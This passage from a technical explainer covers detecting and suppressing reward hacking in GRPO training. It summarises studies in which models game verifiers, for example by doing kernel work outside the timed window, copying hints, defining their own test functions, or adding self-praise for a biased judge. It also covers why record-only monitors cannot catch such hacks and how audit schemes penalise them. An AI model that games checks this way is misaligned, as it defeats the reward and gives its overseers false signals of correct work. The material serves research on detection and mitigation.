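| Pooled standard deviation of rewards | yes | no |
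| Share of zero-variance groups | yes | no |
| Median or other quantiles of rewards | no | no |
| Mean, maximum and minimum advantage | no | yes |

The two batches would differ in standard deviation and zero-variance groups under TRL's default metrics, and in maximum reward under Trinity's. Neither set of metrics includes the share of rollouts that passed. TRL also logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function separately, so a team that scores each gate with its own function can recover some of this information.

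A metric's definition can change while its name stays the same. According to Hugging Face, TRL's *reward_std* is now the standard deviation over the full batch. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defined it as the average standard deviation within groups. Von Csefalvay still uses the older definition, calls the metric the most important one for GRPO and suggests a warning when it falls below 0.05. Under the newer definition, that warning could fail completely, because a batch containing only all-pass and all-fail groups can still have a *reward_std* of 0.5. The code of the installed version shows which definition applies.

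verl has a similar trap in the function that combines metric values from different parts of a step. If a metric's name contains "max", verl keeps the largest value. If it contains "min", it keeps the smallest, and otherwise it takes the mean. A custom metric named *group_max_mean*, intended as the average of the groups' highest rewards, would therefore become a maximum. A median or standard deviation computed separately for each part would become an average of medians or standard deviations, which generally differs from the value for the whole batch.

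*Training Metrics*, the documentation for the RLinf library, also lists the mean, maximum and minimum advantage, but it recommends judging performance by the success rate in the simulator.

### What to log and in what order to read it

Storing every reward with its prompt and the gate it reached allows any of these statistics to be computed later. A run of 1,000 steps with 4,096 rollouts each produces about four million rewards, which take up only 16 megabytes at four bytes each. A dashboard can show the statistics in the following order, from what the batch contains to its rarest results.

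1. The share of rollouts that failed at each gate, hit the length limit or passed, counted before any filtering.
2. The shares of groups in which all rollouts failed, all passed or the results were mixed, judged by the task itself and not by small bonuses.
3. The median and average within-group standard deviation. If the average is much larger, a few groups hold most of the variance.
4. The mean reward with its standard error, next to the mean without the highest reward.
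5. The quartiles and 90th percentile of the passing rollouts' rewards.
6. The maximum, with the number of rollouts behind it, a repeat measurement and the full text of the rollout, so that someone can check how it earned its reward.

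## How reward hacking appears in the rewards, and when it does not

Reward hacking can produce implausibly high scores. It can also produce the same scores as legitimate solutions, in which case it can't be detected from the rewards alone. The model can also raise one part of the reward to its maximum while another part, or a quality the reward doesn't measure, gets worse.

### Implausibly high rewards

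Early in the training of CUDA-L1, 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8 per cent) did some of their work outside the interval the verifier timed. Li, Wang and colleagues report that this exploit produced an artificial overall speed-up of 18×. If 18× is the mean over all 250 kernels, and the other 168 averaged 3.12×, as the finished model's kernels did, the hacked kernels averaged about 48×. The exploit would have raised the median far less, since most of the kernels did not use it.

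Instructions in the prompt did not stop the exploit, so Li, Wang and colleagues changed the timer to wait for all the work to finish. They also found kernels that shrank the problem or reused stored results. Users of the published code discovered another exploit, which postponed the computation until after the timer had stopped.

A legitimate kernel can also earn a very high reward, as the 64× speedup for diagonal matrices shows. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore inspect the code when the reward jumps suddenly. They use a second model to check the suspicious kernel against the three most similar cases in a database of known hacks. They also smooth sharp increases in reward before the update.

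Hardware limits can settle some cases. A kernel that has to move one gigabyte through GPU memory with a bandwidth of two terabytes per second needs at least half a millisecond, so any shorter measured time is an error or a hack.

Reward hacking does not produce an outlier in the rewards if the reward function has a cap. Under the rule that limits speed-ups to 3×, a hacked kernel measured at 48× gets the same reward as a legitimate one at 3×, so the log should include the measured speed-up as well as the reward. A group also has no outlier once all its rollouts use the exploit, because their rewards are then about the same.

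### Hacks that score the same as honest passes

With pass/fail rewards, a hack that passes gets the same reward as a correct answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training with automatic checks.

In the language-model experiment, the model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule table in the prompt. An answer was correct only if all twelve digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten were not, so the model could hack the reward by copying the hint.

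Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. The table shows results in per cent on unseen test prompts for two fine-tuning mixtures.

| Rejected answers in the mixture | Stage | Accepted | Correct | Hacked share |
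|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 56.2 |
| 40% | after GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.8 |
| 20% | before GRPO | 80.5 | 31.2 | 61.2 |
| 20% | after GRPO | 98.8 | 0.5 | 99.5 |

The first run would look successful in its log. The mean reward rises from about 0.70 to 0.99, and the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.006. If every prompt had the same acceptance rate, the share of groups with zero variance would rise from 5 to 95 per cent, as it does when a model masters its task.

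The experiment was designed to produce hacking. The model had learned the hack before GRPO began and already used it more often than it answered correctly. The result shows that GRPO can make such a model hack almost every time within 320 rollouts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Why the hacked share grows

A hack and a correct answer in the same group receive the same advantage, so the advantages alone do not explain why one displaces the other. Moya and colleagues illustrate the cause with a policy that can give only three answers to a prompt: a correct one, a hack and one that the verifier rejects. Each answer has an adjustable score, and raising the score makes that answer more probable.

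Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. When training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the correct answer and the hack, which are both accepted, each gain score at a rate of (1 − p) times their own probability. The more common of the two gains score faster because the model samples it more often.

The rows of the table show these rates at successive points in training, starting when the hack is slightly ahead. All figures are percentages.

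| Accepted | Correct | Hack | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 78 | 27 | 50 | 65 |
| 89 | 28 | 61 | 68 |
| 95 | 26 | 69 | 73 |
| 99 | 19 | 80 | 81 |
| 99.8 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

At first, the correct answer and the hack, which are both accepted, gain probability from the rejected answer. The probability of the correct answer peaks at about 28 per cent and then falls, while the acceptance rate keeps rising. In the limit, the hack's probability approaches 1, however small its initial lead. If the correct answer leads at the start, its probability approaches 1 instead. Because there is only one prompt, dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves along this path but not the path.

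Real models share parameters between answers, so making one answer more probable also changes the probabilities of the others. The general growth condition accounts for this. Let u_c, u_h and u_r be the directions in which the parameters must move to raise the logarithm of the total probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, respectively, fastest. Let q be the hacked share. The condition then follows in three steps.

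1. The reward gradient is proportional to (1 − q)u_c + q·u_h − u_r. It moves the policy towards correct answers and hacks in proportion to their shares of the accepted answers, and away from rejected ones.
2. The hacked share grows if this movement raises the log-probability of hacks more than that of correct answers. This means that the gradient must point partly along u_h − u_c.
3. Multiplying the two gives the condition (u_h − u_c)·(u_c − u_r) + q·|u_h − u_c|² > 0.

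Moya and colleagues call the second term *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share if the directions stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term, *leakage*, can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. In the three-answer policy, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share q grows only if it exceeds one half. When leakage is positive, the hacked share grows even if hacks are rare.

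Correctness does not always fall when the hacked share grows. In the table, the ratio of hacks to correct answers rises from the beginning, but correctness falls only when the shift towards hacks outweighs the rise in acceptance.

Moya and colleagues saw the same dependence on the starting point in simulated policies that chose among fixed responses. All the policies began with two-thirds of their responses accepted. When half of the accepted responses were initially hacks, correctness fell throughout. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 10 per cent it rose for as long as they recorded it. True performance can therefore rise early in a run and still fall later.

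### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record can reliably detect such hacks if the verifier's labels are the only feedback on correctness. The proof compares two situations with the same verifier, starting model and random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in the first situation, but some are wrong in the second.

Training begins with the same prompt and the same sampled answer in both situations. The verifier gives the same label, so the algorithm makes the same update, and the next answer is the same too. The same holds at every later step, so the two records are identical, including all rewards, gradients and model parameters. An alarm computed from the record must therefore go off in both situations or in neither, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

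Knowing that hacks exist does not help to find them. Any accepted answer is right under one possible standard of correctness and wrong under another, and the record is the same under both. An adjustment to training based only on the record therefore cannot be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

The result assumes that any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong ones is possible, that the verifier stays fixed, and that it accepts every correct answer. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct answers would not make detection easier, because it only adds possibilities.

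The theorem does not rule out a useful monitor, but such a monitor needs information about the task that the verifier's labels lack. In practice, people have some of this information. Someone who knows the rule the digits should follow can identify a hack as soon as they see that ten of the twelve digits come from the hint. Recognising an impossible kernel time similarly requires knowledge of the hardware.

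Reward rises and variance falls both when the model learns the task and when it learns a hack, so neither change shows which it has learned. Collecting more rewards from the same verifier makes the curves more precise but does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### One quality saturates while another falls

Rewarding only part of a task can worsen performance on the rest. In a small exploratory run, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct received reward only for placing its final answer to a GSM8K problem between the requested tags. Over 100 steps, the share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy occurred in the first 20 steps, by which point it was 0.060.

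Rewarding only the presence of the right answer reversed the pattern, and the format score fell from 0.390 to 0.062. With a weight of 0.7 on the answer and 0.3 on format, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and the format score rose to 0.838. Each result comes from one run, so the exact numbers may not repeat, but the collapse in the format-only run is large.

In the format-only run, the reward correctly showed that the answers were in the right format, so only a separate measure of their accuracy could reveal the problem. When a reward adds several components together, a gain in one can hide a loss in another, so each component needs its own curve. Once a component reaches its maximum for every answer, it no longer varies within groups, and only the other components affect the advantages.

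*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of reward hacking in models that answer questions about charts. When the models were rewarded only for format, their reward grew to 4.7 times its starting value, while their accuracy grew to only 1.1 times its starting value.

They also trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model that took no part in the training then judged the outputs. It classed 42.6 per cent of the two-billion-parameter model's outputs as hacks. The rate for the 32-billion-parameter model was 18.3 per cent, but the judge still found over half of that model's outputs worse than those from before reinforcement learning. When the reward also compared outputs with reference answers,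 the two rates fell to 25.5 and 11.9 per cent.

To separate new hacks from weaknesses the earlier model already had, Yao and colleagues compare each output with that model's output for the same question. They compute the hack rate among only the outputs whose reward has risen. In several of their runs, this rate was higher than the overall hack rate, which means the gains in reward were concentrated in hacks. The method needs a judge other than the verifier, and errors by that judge affect both rates.

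In a more extreme test, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and everything else earned −1. The hack rate was 48 to 53 per cent with GRPO across model sizes and 67 to 68 per cent with leave-one-out training. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to standardisation, which they say dilutes the extreme reward. Standardisation cannot be the whole explanation, because DAPO also standardises and still reached 67.2 per cent with the smallest model, though only 45.5 per cent with the eight-billion-parameter model. Leave-one-out advantages keep the full gap of 6 between the two rewards, so larger steps may explain part of the difference.

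### Measuring the gap between proxy and true reward

With a second measurement, researchers can see when the proxy reward diverges from the true reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CHERRL, a test environment in which the point of divergence is known. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as the verifier and scores each answer against written criteria. These verifiers often have biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers.

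CHERRL adds a known bias to the judge. The proxy reward is the ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on this sum with GRPO and tracked the ordinary score separately. The average gap between the proxy reward and the ordinary score is half the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.25 means that half of the answers have it.

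They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both exceed their thresholds. They try twelve pairs of thresholds and take the most frequent result, to limit the influence of any one choice. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common among answers that did the task well than among those that did not.

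| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, hacking began earlier in runs with a higher odds ratio. If good answers often contain the feature, training reinforces it along with them, much as positive leakage favours hacks. There were only six runs, but their order of onset stayed the same when Wang, Hao and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. Two other settings, blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, showed no hacking, possibly because the model hardly ever produced those features by chance.

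Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly, so a run can look normal for hundreds of steps and then change within a hundred. The exception was the layout bonus. The share of high-scoring answers using the rewarded layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent, whatever the size of the bonus. The model could produce this layout on request only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

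The second measurement must not share the bias of the first. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 per cent, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without a bonus. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that some hacks also match that judge's preferences.

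Real runs have no perfectly clean score to subtract, but a team can approximate one by regularly applying a slower, stricter check to a sample of rollouts. Audit schemes also use such checks to change the update.

### Finding hacks by comparing rollouts

Language models can also look for hacks in the rollouts, and they do better when they see several rollouts at once. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on TRACE, a set of 517 programming conversations of about 26 turns each. An AI agent wrote the conversations, and software engineers reviewed them. About half contain a hack, drawn from 54 types.

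The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it judged each conversation alone and 63 per cent when it judged them in clusters. Deshpande and colleagues call this score the detection rate, but it is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks found. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked conversations and one for harmless ones. The F1 score for hacked conversations combines the share of flagged conversations that contain a hack with the share of hacks that the detector flags.

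On a set divided this evenly, random guessing would score about 50 per cent, and calling every conversation harmless would score about 33. The score for judging conversations one at a time is therefore poor, though a model with a low score can still behave usefully. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged conversations one at a time, it flagged no harmless ones but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it judged them in clusters of ten.

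Detectors also had to identify the type of hack, and most of the improvement on that task came from increasing the cluster size from one conversation to five. They did best on mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, and worst on hacks that depended on the purpose of the task. They often treated a hack as acceptable because the user had accepted it or the agent had openly described its shortcut.

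The clusters resemble the groups in GRPO, but a GRPO group contains repeated attempts at one prompt by one policy, while the conversations in TRACE come from more than 37 areas of engineering. It is therefore uncertain how well the scores apply to a training run.

All the detectors identified the kind of hack better when 90 per cent of a cluster was harmless than when 25 per cent was. Comparison within a group should therefore work best while hacks are rare. At the end of the first digit-replacement run, only 2.2 per cent of answers were correct. If that rate held for every prompt, 84 per cent of groups of eight would contain no correct answer to compare against. A team that saves rollouts from early in the run can compare later rollouts with those instead.

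Wang, Hao and colleagues had their detection agent make this kind of comparison over time. It received the prompts, answers, proxy scores and rubrics from the six hacked CHERRL runs, but not the ordinary judge's separate score or any information about the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrowed down when it had spread. The best version's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Every run contained a hack, so the comparison does not measure false alarms.

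### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Some verifiers, like a faulty timer, make errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. The distribution of these errors is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty does not stop a policy from exploiting such errors.

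The reason is that the KL divergence measures changes in probability and takes no account of how large the rewards are. Suppose that the reference model obtains a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that the rewards above 100,000 are all errors. Such an error then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A new policy that produces one in every thousand answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL divergence of

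0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹⁵) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.027.

This divergence is tiny, yet the errors raise the average reward by at least 100. By exploiting still larger and rarer reward errors, a policy can raise the average without limit while its divergence shrinks towards zero, even if its answers are no better than the reference model's.

With normally distributed rewards, the same method barely raises the average reward. Moving one answer in a thousand to rewards six standard deviations above the mean increases KL divergence by about 0.013 but raises the average by only about 0.006 standard deviations.

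Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead. It has a parameter α, called the order, and approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to answers whose probability has increased by a large factor. For order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the average squared probability ratio under the reference model. In the example, this is about ln(0.001² / 10⁻¹⁵) = 20.7, so a low limit would exclude the policy.

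Order 2 helps because it limits the gain in average reward. If the divergence is D, the gain is at most √(e^D − 1) times the standard deviation of the rewards under the reference model. In the example, that standard deviation is 0.87 if all rewards are at least 1, so a divergence of 0.027 allows a gain of at most 0.14. The same amount of KL divergence allowed a gain of more than 100.

Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for distributions in which the probability of a reward above t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). A smaller θ means a heavier tail, and θ = 2 corresponds to the normal distribution. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the reference measure of quality than a KL penalty did.

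By the same theory, the average of the highest of n rewards grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ) for θ below 1. Going from 8 to 4,096 rollouts quadruples ln n, so this expression grows 16-fold for θ = 0.5, while the corresponding expression for a normal distribution only doubles. The maximum therefore depends even more strongly on batch size when errors are heavy-tailed.

The argument against the KL penalty shows what the training objective permits, but a run may never find it. No run samples an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and the update can directly reinforce a hack only after the run samples it. The danger is greater for hacks that the model can learn gradually. The argument also depends on training maximising the average reward, as it does with centred advantages. Standardised advantages cannot exceed √(G − 1), so one huge error has a limited effect on its own rollout. Methods such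 as STAR-GRPO also limit its effect on the rest of the group.

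## Auditing rewarded samples and penalising the hacks that are caught

A team cannot tell from the rewards alone which accepted answers are hacks, so finding them requires a second, stricter check. Such a check often exists but takes too much compute to run on every rollout. For example, a programming task may have a full test suite as well as a few quick tests. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to use a limited number of these stricter checks during GRPO training. (They are a different team from the developers of CUDA-L1.) They call the quick check the weak verifier and the stricter one the strong verifier. An *audit* runs the strong verifier on a rollout that the weak verifier has accepted.

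An audit scheme has to settle which accepted rollouts to check and what reward a hack gets once an audit has caught it.

### The reward for a caught hack

In one of their environments, an answer that passes the weak verifier gets 3.5 and a well-formed answer that fails gets 0.5. Suppose that a group of 16 contains four hacks and twelve failures. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.30, so without an audit each hack has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. (With the divisor G − 1, which Li and colleagues use, the hacks have +1.68.)

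Treating a caught hack as a failure and resetting its reward to 0.5 makes all 16 rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. The group no longer reinforces the hack, but it doesn't discourage it either.

Li and colleagues recommend a *reflected penalty* of 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing. Here it is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, which is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. The mean becomes −0.25. The hacks are now 2.25 below the mean instead of 2.25 above it, and the failures are 0.75 above it instead of 0.75 below. The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage changes sign but not size.

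The table also shows a mixed group, with four hacks, two correct answers and ten failures.

| Reward for each hack | Four hacks, twelve failures: hack / failure | Mixed group: hack / failure / correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.29 / −0.77 / +1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 0 | −0.38 / −0.38 / +2.65 |
| −2.5 | −1.73 / +0.58 | −1.46 / +0.21 / +1.88 |

In the mixed group, a reward of 0.5 is enough to make the hacks less probable, because the correct answers raise the mean above 0.5. The reflected penalty discourages the hacks much more strongly, but it also reduces the advantage of the correct answers and gives the failures a small positive advantage.

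With standardised advantages, any reward below 0.5 exactly reverses the first group's update, because the group then has only two reward levels. In one run, Li and colleagues used −0.25 instead of −2.5 and still suppressed hacking. With centred advantages, the strength of the reversal depends on the reward, and −0.25 would reverse the update at only a quarter of its original strength.

### Which rollouts to audit

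An uncaught hack in a group with k passes has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), which is largest when few other rollouts pass. If an audit catches the hack, the reflected penalty lowers its advantage by twice that amount. The table shows this for groups of 16 in which every pass is a hack.

| Hacks in the group | Advantage of each hack | Change per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | 7.75 |
| 4 | +1.73 | 3.46 |
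| 8 | +1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve audits can reverse the advantages of all the hacks in three groups with four hacks each, or in one group with twelve. Auditing the three groups removes three times as much total advantage from the hacks. If all 16 samples in a group are hacks, auditing them all has no effect, because the penalty lowers every reward equally and leaves no variance.

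Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they use up a budget set at a fixed fraction of the batch's passes. If a batch has 60 passes and the budget is one third, they can audit 20. If the groups have 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 12, 12 and 12 passes, the first four take 16 audits. The fifth needs eight but only four remain, so they audit it with probability one half.

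They compare schemes by *hack mass*, which is the sum of the hacks' advantages in each group, divided by G and added up over the groups. The group of four hacks and twelve failures has a hack mass of +0.43 without an audit and −0.43 with the reflected penalty. They prove that auditing low-pass groups first gives the lowest expected hack mass among schemes that audit whole groups, select them only by their number of passes and use a fixed penalty.

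The proof requires that the benefit per audit does not rise with the number of passes. This condition can fail if hacks are concentrated in groups where most rollouts pass. Li and colleagues checked the rule on rollouts from saved models, in 144 combinations of model state, audit settings and objective. The rule was the best of its class in 123 combinations and very close to the best in the other 21.

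### Why a huge penalty on one rollout saturates

A standard statistical alternative is to audit single rollouts at random, each with probability p, and to enlarge the correction to make up for the hacks that the audits miss. This is inverse-propensity weighting (IPW). If c is the reward a caught hack would get in a full audit, IPW gives it

a + (c − a)/p.

The average reward of a hack over many random draws is then c. Centred advantages depend linearly on the rewards, so the average update also equals that of a full audit. In the second environment, where a is 1.2, b is 0.2 and p is 0.28, IPW changes the reflected penalty from −0.8 to −5.94.

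Standardising breaks this equality, because it limits the effect of an extreme penalty on its own rollout and raises the advantages of the others. If a group of eight contains four hacks and four failures, and the audits catch one hack, the caught hack gets an advantage of −2.59, each failure +0.18 and each uncaught hack +0.63. The update therefore reinforces the three uncaught hacks more strongly than the honest failures. Averaged over the number of hacks caught, the group's hack mass is +0.02, compared with +0.5 without audits and −0.5 with a full audit.

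Even with saturation, single-rollout audits sometimes work better than whole-group audits. Auditing this same group as a whole with probability 0.28 would give a higher average hack mass, +0.22. When Li and colleagues applied a very heavy penalty of −11.5 to 40 per cent of the accepted rollouts, hacking averaged about 29 percentage points lower with random single rollouts than with random whole groups. The single-rollout penalties fell in many more groups and reduced the advantage of the uncaught hacks in each. Even so, hacking rose again to 13.7 per cent in one of the two runs.

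### The experiments

The LeetCode environment comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wong, Engels and Nanda. The model solves programming problems, and the weak verifier runs a function named *run_tests*. If the model's answer defines its own *run_tests*, the verifier runs that instead of the problem's tests. The strong verifier is the problem's real test suite.

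The other environment is *Countdown-Code* (2026), by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues. The model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, using each number once. It writes a test file and a solution file that contains the expression and the target. The usual hack is to replace the target with the expression's value. The true reward is exact and takes little compute, because a program can check the expression against the original numbers and target.

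| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B, with a small trainable adapter | Qwen2.5-3B, all parameters trained |
| Prompts × rollouts per step | 16 × 16 | 32 × 8 |
| Reward for passing / failing | 3.5 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Budget, as a share of accepted rollouts | 33% | 28% |
| Share of hacks at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |

Each run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that had already learned the hack. Before each comparison, Li and colleagues recorded its methods, main measure and decision rule. They also ran the strong verifier on every rollout to measure the results, but did not use those extra labels in training.

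The table gives the share of LeetCode rollouts that were hacks in the last ten steps.

| Accepted rollouts audited | Reward for a caught hack | Runs | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 53% |
| A third, low-pass groups first | −2.5 | 3 | 0–0.2% |
| A third, groups in random order | −2.5 | 3 | 36–52% |
| A third, single rollouts at random | −2.5 | 3 | 46–56% |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 1 | 0.04% |
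| The eight groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 1 | 46% |
| Eight random groups | 0.5 | 1 | 42% |
| All | 0.5 | 3 | 1–21% |
| All | −2.5 | 3 | 0% |

Auditing low-pass groups and applying the reflected penalty together almost eliminated hacking within about ten steps. Random audits failed even with the reflected penalty, and auditing low-pass groups failed when caught hacks only lost their reward. The low-pass scheme also used roughly 1,350 audits per run, about half as many as random group order, because the number of accepted rollouts fell as the hacks disappeared.

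The single Countdown-Code run with random group order gave a similar result. It ended with 50 per cent hacks, compared with 0.08 per cent when low-pass groups came first.

In LeetCode, counting only hacks understates the difference between random group audits and low-pass audits. An answer that defines its own *run_tests* counts as a hack only if its solution also fails, and the strong verifier counts it as correct otherwise. After random group audits, 84 to 95 per cent of answers defined their own tests, compared with less than 0.4 per cent after low-pass audits. On new problems, the randomly audited models defined their own tests almost equally often on easy and hard ones, but hacks made up 2 per cent of answers on the easiest third and 32 per cent on the hardest.

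This may also explain why a full audit with a reward of 0.5 left some hacking. Correct answers that define their own tests keep their full reward, and groups containing only hacks and failures produce no update against defining tests.

### Too few audits

A budget of 20 per cent was enough to suppress hacking in LeetCode, but a budget of 10 per cent left hacking at 40 to 45 per cent. With a heavier penalty of −11.5 at the lower budget, hacking fell to 2 per cent around the middle of the run, then rose to 10 per cent by the end and to 45 per cent within ten steps when the run was continued. Standardisation limits the extra effect of a heavier penalty, and eliminates it in a group that contains only hacks and failures.

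Enlarging the correction after standardisation avoids that limit. Li and colleagues multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, and hacking fell to 0.04 per cent with 456 audits in total. This result comes from one run, and they calculated the factor from rollouts whose true labels they already knew.

### Predicting whether hacking will stop

The hack mass can be computed before training, from the starting model's rollouts on about 1,000 prompts. A negative value predicts that the audit scheme will suppress hacking to below 2 per cent, and a positive value predicts that at least 10 per cent will remain. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs. Li and colleagues recorded 16 of these predictions in advance, and 13 were right. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2, 3.4 and 7.9 per cent.

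The method is less well tested than these figures suggest. Many of the 39 runs repeat the same scheme with different random seeds, and Li and colleagues did not compare the predictions with any simpler rule's. The size of the hack mass also did not reliably indicate how much hacking would remain. A scheme that audited only part of each group had a lower hack mass than the low-pass scheme but left more hacking, 48 per cent compared with 31.

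### The accuracy cost of unbiased corrections

Two methods in the Countdown-Code experiments were designed to match a full audit on average. One was IPW with centred advantages. The other, from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, corrects the advantages of whole groups. It calculates an audited group's advantages with and without the audit results, then divides the difference by the probability of auditing the group.

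For example, in a group of eight with four hacks and four failures, a hack has an advantage of +1 without an audit and −1 with one. If the audit probability is 0.28, the method gives the hack +1 when it skips the group and 1 − 2/0.28 = −6.14 when it audits it. The average is −1, the same as if every group were audited, but each update either reinforces the hack moderately or penalises it very strongly.

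Both methods suppressed hacking to about 2 per cent or less. The table shows how many percentage points higher the low-pass scheme scored on 1,000 new problems in each of three runs.

| Compared with | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | +6.1 | +11.8 | +7.3 |
| Group-level correction | +8.0 | +11.5 | +10.0 |
| Full audit | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.2 |

A full audit has the same average update as the group-level correction but lost almost no accuracy, so the loss must come from the randomness of the corrections and from how the audits are distributed. In one run of the group-level correction, Li and colleagues audited low-pass groups more often, which recovered 6.8 of the 8 points lost. However, they used 5,250 additional labels to choose the audit probabilities, and they could not identify which part of the randomness reduces accuracy.

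Unfinished answers don't explain the loss. With IPW, up to 14 per cent of answers were cut off at the length limit, but only 9 of 1,779 became correct when the models could continue. The lack of standardisation in the IPW runs doesn't explain it either, because the low-pass scheme became more accurate without standardisation, though its answers also became longer.

On LeetCode, the group-level correction was about as accurate as the low-pass scheme. But accuracy on LeetCode had hardly changed even when half of the answers were hacks, so this comparison could easily miss a real difference between the two methods.

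### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues leave the rewards unchanged and correct the parameter update. Their *projected audit correction* (PAC) has four steps.

1. Estimate g, the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, from the weak verifier's rewards.
2. Estimate h, the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest, from the audited rollouts. If each accepted rollout has a probability ρ of an audit, each caught hack counts 1/ρ times.
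3. Remove the part of h that points along g, which leaves v = h − (g·h / |g|²) g.
4. Make the usual GRPO update, then move the parameters a set distance in the direction opposite to v.

Because v is at right angles to g, a small step against v leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so the correct answers gain whatever probability the hacks lose.

The three-answer policy from the earlier discussion of hacked shares shows the difference. Its probabilities are 20 per cent for the correct answer, 30 for the hack and 50 for the rejected answer. Moving directly against h transfers only about a tenth of the hack's lost probability to the correct answer, and the rest goes to the rejected answer. Moving against v transfers all of the lost probability to the correct answer, although the hack loses probability more slowly for the same multiple of the correction.

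In the digit-replacement experiment, where ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2 per cent correct answers, PAC reached 97.2 per cent. When a quarter of the accepted answers were audited, an average of 72 per run, it still reached 95.2 per cent. The projection mainly made learning faster. After five rounds, PAC had 85 per cent correct answers on a separate set of prompts, compared with 66 per cent for the correction without projection. However, the correction without projection ended slightly higher than PAC, at 98.4 per cent, or 96.1 per cent with the reduced audits.

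PAC did much worse in Countdown-Code, where Li and colleagues found a final hack rate of 65 per cent with PAC and 15 per cent without the projection. They had to adapt the method because the original version ruined the model within one step when it trained all the parameters. The weak verifier's reward also kept reinforcing hacks at every step, so the correction had to outweigh it. Moya and colleagues made their correction at least as large as the ordinary update. The Countdown-Code result comes from one run of an adapted method, so it shows that PAC can be hard to transfer but not that the original idea is wrong.

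### Limits of the evidence

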